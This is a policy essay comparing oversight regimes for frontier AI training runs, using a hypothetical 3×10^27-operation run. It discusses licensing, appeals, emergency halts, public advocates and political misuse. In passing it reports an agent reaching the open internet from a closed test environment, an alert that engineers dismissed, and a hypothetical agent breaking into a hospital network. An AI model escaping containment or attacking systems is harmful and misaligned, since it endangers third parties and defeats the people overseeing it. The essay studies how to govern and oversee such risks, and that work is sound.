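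AI companies and American funding agencies both rule on experiments they want done. Of the current bodies, only the HFEA both uses evidence the applicant did not write and publishes its reasons. It also has the easiest job, with about a dozen research licences to supervise. None of these bodies gives people exposed to an experiment their own right to appeal against its approval. The residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, came closest in the 1970s, because they could vote out the councillors who let the research go ahead.

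### One training run under five arrangements

Suppose that an American company plans to train a model with 3 × 10^27 operations over 100 days, and to share it with outside partners on day 130. From day 60, its researchers will use an unfinished version to help with AI research. The company does

3 × 10^27 ÷ 100 = 3 × 10^25 operations a day

so it passes the European Union's threshold after eight hours and the threshold in the three American state laws on day 4. At 10^15 operations per second for each chip, the run would keep about 350,000 H100s busy.

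| Arrangement | When outsiders first learn of the run | Who could stop it | Who could appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company control | By day 15 in Europe, if the company plans to sell there; as late as day 150 in California | The chief executive or the board | Nobody, as no public body has decided anything |
| US control without a statute | About day 100, or earlier if the company chooses | The Commerce Secretary, in part | The company |
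| SAFE AI Act (draft) | By day 60, if the rules cover unfinished models; notice before training not stated | The Commerce Secretary | Not stated, beyond a promise of "due process" |
| Embryo-style licence | About four months before day 1 | The licence committee | The company; anyone else would have to ask a court to review the decision |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Before day 1 | Either government | Nobody, though the company's government could complain to the council |

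"Not stated" means that neither the announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs nor the account by Hashim and colleagues settles the point.

Under company control, the two dates differ because Europe requires notice that a large model is on its way, while California requires a quarterly summary of the risks from using it in-house. A summary that arrived three months after day 60 would reach the state fifty days after the run had ended. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, none of which lets an official halt the run. The company might still choose to stop. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, but a company that pauses voluntarily can resume without outside approval.

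Under President Trump's June order, officials would probably see the model on day 100, thirty days before the outside partners. By then it would have been helping with research for forty days. The Commerce Secretary could send an export letter sooner if he heard about the run, but the letter would mainly bind foreign staff and users, and American citizens could continue training. The scope of the review is also uncertain. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026) lists unanswered questions, including which models the unpublished framework covers and who may see it.

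Under the SAFE draft, government evaluators would test a model before internal deployment, so the timing of the test depends on how the final text defines that term. In this run, the company starts using the unfinished model in its research on day 60. If that counts as internal deployment, the evaluators would test the model before then. If the term covers only finished models, the formal test would come on day 100. Evaluators already working in the building might well hear about the run on day 1, but that is less useful than having a right to be told.

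An authority modelled on the HFEA would know much earlier, because the company would have to apply about four months ahead. Its committee could split the approval, as the HFEA's did for genome editing, by allowing training to begin but requiring a second decision before the model was used in any AI research. The company would need to apply for that second decision well before day 60 or do without the model's help while it waited. If the committee published its minutes as quickly as in the Crick case, the public could read its reasons about two weeks after the first decision.

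MIRI's draft treaty would forbid the run, which would pass the upper limit of 10^24 operations after 48 minutes and finish at 3,000 times that limit. A cluster of 350,000 chips would also have to be in a monitored facility, so inspectors would know about the cluster before training began. The company could proceed only with an exemption, which both governments would have to support. Under Belfield's proposal or Plan A, the company's own national regulator would decide instead.

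Suppose that on day 75 a security tool shows an agent reaching the open internet, and the engineers on call decide to continue the run, as OpenAI's did on 27 June. California would learn of it by day 90 if the company classed the event as a critical safety incident. An embedded government evaluator might learn of it the same afternoon. The embryo-style authority, which had known about the run for more than six months, could suspend the licence as soon as it learned of the alert. But unless the licence required the company to report dismissed alerts, the authority could know less about the incident than the other overseers, despite knowing the most about the plan.

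Drug regulators have an easier job than regulators of AI training experiments would. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto, with each power strengthening the other. Companies test carefully when the results decide whether they may proceed, and they want to stay on good terms with a regulator whose approval they will need for their next product. But the system relies on conditions that drugs happen to meet. The regulator can identify the molecule it regulates, follows the trials on roughly the same schedule as the company, and knows where to look for most of the likely harm, such as liver damage.

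Frontier AI meets the condition of having few enough companies to watch, and a run this large would be hard to hide. It does badly on the other conditions. The model on day 60 of a run is different from the model on day 100, and there is no agreed list of what could go wrong with either. An authority could partly solve these problems by licensing a run in stages, each with its own tests, and by giving its inspectors the same results as the company at the same time.

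### What makes a decision legitimate

An authority could learn everything on day 1 and still lack the right to decide. Rost borrows a three-part test from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, who in 2007 described accountability as a relationship between an actor and the forum it answers to. The forum might be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a professional body, and a public agency usually answers to several.

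Bovens's definition is useful because it makes people name the forum. When a company says it is accountable to the public, people can ask where the public puts its questions and what happens if the answers are poor. Rost rates accountability as strong in American regulation of medical devices that use AI, because manufacturers must submit evidence, answer to advisory committees and the regulator, and face recalls. Companies would have to answer to an AI authority in a similar way, but the authority would also have to answer to someone, or it would simply replace one unaccountable decider with another.

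Bovens also gave three reasons for wanting accountability: it lets voters control those who act for them, prevents abuses of power, and helps institutions learn from mistakes. These aims can conflict. A public hearing that ends with a resignation serves voters well, but it may also lead others in the agency to write less down, which would make it harder to learn from mistakes.

International bodies raise a harder problem, because no world electorate exists to hold them to account. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane took this up in 2006. They thought the consent of governments was too weak a test, since many governments do not represent their people, and that a global democracy was out of reach. Their own standard lies in between. An institution should have the continuing consent of democratic states and meet three further conditions:

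- it does not persist in serious injustice, such as violating basic human rights
- it brings benefits that people could not get from a feasible alternative
- it does roughly what it claims to do, by its own procedures

Outsiders can't judge any of this without information, so Buchanan and Keohane also wanted institutions to be open enough for independent groups to check their work and dispute their goals. They deliberately required less than full justice, because people who disagree about justice still need institutions they can all work with. An authority can therefore be legitimate even if it gets some decisions wrong. A company refused permission for an experiment would then have a reason to obey the ruling while it appealed, even if it thought the ruling was mistaken.

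MIRI's draft does best on the second condition, because if an AI built anywhere could kill everyone, no country can protect itself alone and the benefit of a joint body is enormous. The draft does much worse on consent. One of the two governments on its council is not a democracy, and the draft would permit attacks on countries that had never joined. Giving other democracies seats would help, though they would also need to see the grounds for any exemption the two founders granted each other.

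Buchanan and Keohane wrote about global institutions, but their third condition also applies to domestic ones. The American testing framework fails it because President Trump's order calls the review voluntary, yet a senior official speaking to Congress later reminded companies of the tools his bureau could use if they did not comply.

Rost adds the philosopher Philip Pettit's condition that nobody should hold unchecked power to interfere in other people's lives. Those affected need a practical way to challenge, review and override decisions. A company fails this test if it can start a run that endangers strangers without asking, and so does an official who can stop the run without giving the company reasons. Rost scored six existing arrangements, from sentencing software to AI companies' voluntary commitments, and found that legitimacy and the ability to contest decisions were under strain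 more consistently than the ability to correct or halt a system. One person made these ratings, and Rost offers the pattern only as a hypothesis. The HFEA fits the pattern, because its power to stop research is firm and its weakest point is the rights of people who object to a licence.

### What each safeguard would have corrected

Most proposals for an AI authority list safeguards that are all easy to agree with, so a better test of each safeguard is which known failure it would have corrected.

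Published reasons would have helped most in June, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. If the department had published even a short explanation, outsiders could have compared it with the treatment of OpenAI two weeks later. Reasons help less if officials write them in stock phrases. The HFEA avoided this in its minutes on genome editing by answering a reviewer's specific objection.

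A record of dissent might have affected OpenAI's decision of 27 June. Published reasons would not have, because nobody outside the company knew it had made a decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a company to record, before it acts, who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it and whether anyone could still reverse it, and to add the outcome afterwards. A supervisor would see the whole record and the public a summary, with the challengers' names kept confidential so that junior staff could object safely. The best sign that this worked would be how many decisions changed after a challenge. If staff add the objections later, the record shows only that somebody disagreed.

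A company cannot do this for each of its thousands of tests, but it could do so whenever staff dismiss a security alert, which would have covered the alert dismissed on 27 June. For a few large steps, such as letting the model join the research on day 60, it could copy the rule for rocket launches that Rosenbacke and colleagues describe, in which every station reports in turn and a single "no-go" holds the launch.

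Whistleblower protection is meant for cases where a company hides the record or never writes it. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, but gives less protection to someone who comes across a danger while doing other work. There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted to go to the authorities before July, so this safeguard might not have changed anything that summer. A right to stop the work could have been more useful. On a Toyota production line, for example, any worker may pull a cord that halts the factory without being punished for it.

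Lay members, like those in Cambridge and at the HFEA, would correct a different fault, experts' tendency to treat the value of their own field as obvious. But they would not have helped interpret the traffic from OpenAI's test environment.

Anthropic never challenged the June letter in court, though the letter's legal grounds were probably weak. The company had products to restore and would need the same department's goodwill for its next model. In Carpenter and Ezell's account, companies are careful because they depend on their regulator. That dependence also makes them reluctant to sue it. A right to appeal to a court still limits what officials will try, but an authority should not take a lack of appeals as proof that it is treating companies fairly.

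Legislators can ask questions that a company would rather not answer. The House hearing in July established that one body inside the Commerce Department had done the analysis behind the letter. The hearing came after Anthropic's models were back online, so it could only help with future cases. How hard legislators press also depends on who controls the committees. Hashim and colleagues expect many more hearings and subpoenas in the scandal over Nvidia's chip sales once Democrats take control of Congress in January.

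Secure funding stops companies from choosing a lenient checker or underfunding a strict one, so it would improve on the present market for AI auditors. But it did not prevent the failure of Credit Suisse, whose supervisor had secure funding and still held back.

The clearest fault in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack was that OpenAI decided which days the investigators examined. An accident inquiry would have corrected this. American aviation has a better model in the National Transportation Safety Board, which is separate from the regulator and so can criticise it as well as the airline. Courts may not admit the board's accident reports as evidence in suits for damages, which makes it easier for the board to focus on causes.

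Rosenbacke and colleagues want such a review to judge the decision regardless of how it turned out. If reviewers punished every bad result, officials would behave like a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. Under their rule, an official who weighed the evidence and answered the warnings in writing would have a defence even if the run ended badly, but one who ignored a warning would not, even if the run had looked safe to everyone else. An inquiry can only prevent later accidents, and with AI the first might be very large, so safeguards that bring bad news to a decision-maker early deserve more effort than those that examine the decision later.

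### Openness against security

Publishing everything would stop an authority from hiding its mistakes, but it would also help thieves and competitors. Deciding who needs to see what resolves much of this conflict. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, finds a gap in the transparency rules of a plan that OpenAI published in June. A company would write its own safety report and then decide what to withhold, on grounds such as trade secrets that are broad enough to cover almost anything. An annual audit would not help, because the auditor would check whether the company had followed its own framework, not whether the report was complete.

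Two of Khan's suggested additions would help. The company would file a full version with a regulator in confidence, and someone other than the company would rule on disputed redactions. Rosenbacke and colleagues would add that secrecy may cover a record's contents but never its existence, and that anyone who withholds something must say why and for how long. If these rules had applied to METR's assessment in October, Anthropic could still have kept its training methods from competitors. But it would have had to persuade a third party that most of the best evidence revealed those methods, and some of the evidence might have come out a year later.

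Some of the conflict remains. The public has to trust the person who rules on redactions, and that person will mostly hear arguments for secrecy. They will also find it safer to withhold a harmless document than to release a dangerous one.

### Independence against democratic control

A regulator whom the president can dismiss may give way when a company the president favours wants to run a risky training experiment. But if nobody can dismiss the regulator, voters cannot correct a regulator whose views on risk they reject. Congress also has limited power to protect regulators from dismissal.

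Britain divided the questions between Parliament and the HFEA. In AI, elected politicians could decide how much risk the public should bear and which experiments to ban, while specialists could decide whether a test environment is properly isolated. A minister who overruled the specialists on isolation would be changing a finding of fact, and everyone could easily see that.

The division is less clear in practice, because somebody has to decide what "unacceptably dangerous" means for a model that no legislator had imagined, and that is partly a value judgement. OpenAI's plan calls for "adaptive institutions" that revise their standards over time. Khan points out that such institutions would also have discretion, leaving them open to constant influence from whichever company understands the technology best. American law ordinarily addresses this by requiring agencies to publish a proposed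 rule, take comments and explain the final version. This often takes a year or more, so an authority could use it for general standards and keep a faster procedure for individual runs.

### Speed against a fair hearing

The third conflict worries companies most. On day 75 of the hypothetical run, an hour's delay might matter, and a hearing would take longer than that. LawAI complains that, even if the danger was real, the June order gave Anthropic no due process, and it wants Congress to fix this as soon as possible.

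American courts have long allowed officials to act before holding a hearing in an emergency. In 1908, the Supreme Court upheld a Chicago ordinance that let inspectors seize and destroy food they considered rotten, because the owner could sue afterwards. The principle would cover a stop order, provided the company gets a hearing soon afterwards and officials have to prove their case.

How much proof they should need depends on how long the halt lasts. Suppose each of the 350,000 chips costs $2 an hour, an invented but plausible price. Leaving them all idle costs about $17 million a day, so

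- a ten-day halt costs about $170 million
- a 45-day halt costs about $760 million

If the feared accident would cost $1 billion, the ten-day halt is worthwhile only if it has at least a 17 per cent chance of preventing the accident, and the 45-day halt needs a 76 per cent chance. If the accident would cost $50 trillion, a one in 300,000 chance is enough to justify the ten-day halt. The calculation leaves out the value of finishing the model sooner and of any other work the chips could do in the meantime. Still, it suggests that officials should be able to order a short halt on reasonable suspicion but need much better evidence to extend it. They should need less evidence when the possible harm is vast.

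Companies and officials can also do most of their arguing before a run starts. Stock exchanges suspend trading when prices fall by a preset amount, and Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the exchanges wrote this rule while everyone was calm. An AI licence could name events that stop a run automatically, such as an agent reaching the internet from a closed environment. The company would get its hearing on the rule before day 1, and nobody would have to decide under pressure on day 75 whether the event was serious enough to stop the run.

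### Why appeals favour the refused company

If the licence committee wrongly refuses a training run, the company knows at once, can measure what it has lost and can afford excellent lawyers. The people endangered by a wrongly approved run may not know that it exists.

Even if they knew, few would have a reason to act. In the earlier invented example, a run with a 0.5 per cent chance of disaster was worth $2.5 billion to the company and left society as a whole $225 billion worse off in expectation. That loss is ninety times the company's gain, but split among eight billion people it is about $28 each, which is too little to justify hiring a lawyer.

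American courts would probably turn away most people who sued to stop a risky AI training experiment. A person who sues must show standing, meaning a concrete injury that has already happened or is imminent, and a small chance of a future disaster rarely qualifies. But in 2006, a federal appeals court let an environmental group challenge exemptions for a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The group had nearly half a million members, and expert figures implied that two to four of them would get skin cancer as a result. That reasoning works when a risk falls on people separately, because a large enough group will almost certainly include a victim. It fails for a catastrophic AI accident, which would harm nearly everyone or nobody, so the size of the group doesn't change the odds.

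A stop-order system makes this more one-sided than a permit system does. An approval is a decision that somebody can try to challenge, but if officials merely decline to halt a run, a court may have nothing to review. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should normally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. FRONTIER's fast hearing is for developers who want an order lifted. A citizen who thought the Secretary should have issued an order would face both obstacles.

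Liability helps somewhat. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If an agent broke into a hospital's network, the hospital could claim for the damage. But liability gives the hospital no say in whether the experiment is run, and it is worth little when the harm exceeds everything the company owns.

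One remedy is to let members of the public object before the authority decides. Agencies do not have to apply the courts' test of standing in their own hearings. The American nuclear regulator generally presumes that people living within 50 miles of a proposed reactor have enough at stake to take part. Distance can't determine who has a stake in a training run, so an AI authority would need another way to keep the number of objections manageable. It could publish an outline of each planned run, allow 28 days for written objections, and hold a hearing only on those that raised new evidence. Objectors would have to say who was funding them, because a competitor might fund objections to delay the run.

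Public objectors would still lack the confidential evidence, but an official advocate could see it. This would be a lawyer with technical staff and security clearance who would argue for the people exposed to the risk. The secret American court that approves intelligence surveillance has something similar. For decades it usually heard only from the government, but in 2015 Congress told it to appoint outside experts to argue in cases that raised significant new questions of law. Those experts advise the court when it asks them to. A public advocate in AI cases would need more, including the right to see every application, a budget that the authority could not cut, and the power to appeal approvals to an independent panel.

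In the invented run, the advocate would read the application four months ahead. If the committee approved the second stage despite doubts about the test environment, the advocate could appeal before day 60. During the appeal, the company could keep training the model but not use it for research, so only the disputed part of the plan would be delayed.

State attorneys general already do a little of this work. Lau and colleagues report that Florida has sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. But attorneys general are mostly elected politicians who choose their own cases, and they see a company's evidence only after starting a dispute.

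A fair objection to the idea is that officials already have reasons to refuse too much, and an advocate who opposed every run would make this worse. Patients who might have gained from a refused model also have no appeal of their own, though the company's appeal happens to serve their interests. The advocate's duty should therefore be to test the evidence and say what changes would make a run acceptable. A reasonable measure of the office's performance would be how often the advocate drops an objection after the company makes those changes.

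### Keeping politics out of the decision

A government that can stop training runs has power over companies that many people rely on for information. It could block a run to punish a critic or approve one to reward a donor. It could also approve a model on the quiet understanding that the company would change how the model describes the president. This may be the worst danger, because the company would have its permit and no reason to complain.

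The secret American framework has already raised such suspicions. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework...* (Hale, 2026) reports a September lawsuit over the government's silence about its testing. That is an allegation, and nobody has shown that officials misused the reviews. Even without misuse, though, policy that depends on one person can change quickly for any reason. Lau and colleagues note that Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" in September and signed an accord on the subject later that month.

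Legislators can start by limiting the grounds for an order. A statute could list the dangers that justify one, such as mass casualties or attacks on critical systems, and forbid officials from considering the political opinions of a model or its developer. But narrow grounds may leave officials unable to stop a test like OpenAI's, as FRONTIER's requirement of an imminent catastrophe shows. It would be better to define the kinds of harm narrowly and allow more leeway on how likely the harm must be.

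Officials should also have to explain why they treated similar models differently. Anthropic said that several other models could reproduce the demonstration behind the June order. Under such a rule, the Commerce Department would have had to show why that was wrong or did not matter. A public log of contacts between the White House, the companies and the authority would help people notice when a decision changed soon after a phone call.

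Anthropic's leaked draft would instead let only a judge in Washington halt a model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). That would make the power hard to misuse, but slow to use in an emergency. If an order took effect immediately but lapsed after ten days unless a judge confirmed it, there would be little delay and most of the protection against misuse would remain.

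None of this catches officials who favour a company by leaving it alone, because a friend of the president whose run goes ahead will not appeal. A second regulator might. Jacobs describes the SAFE draft as "a floor – not a ceiling", leaving states free to go further, and the coalition's September letter to the Senate, published by ARI, asked Congress to preserve that freedom. If the Commerce Department did not act, California still could, provided its own law gave it the power. But somebody could misuse each additional authority too, and a company might face a hostile governor instead of a hostile president. Having several regulators therefore guards better against leniency than against harassment, while courts guard better against harassment.

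The government's own experiments need the same oversight. Armed forces and intelligence agencies may want to train models for hacking or weapons, and officials could be tempted to exempt that work from rules they enforce on everyone else. An agent that escaped from a military test would be just as dangerous to a hospital as one from a company. Much of this work has to stay secret, but inspectors who have security clearance and report to the legislature could examine it, and the advocate for the public could take part in the hearing.
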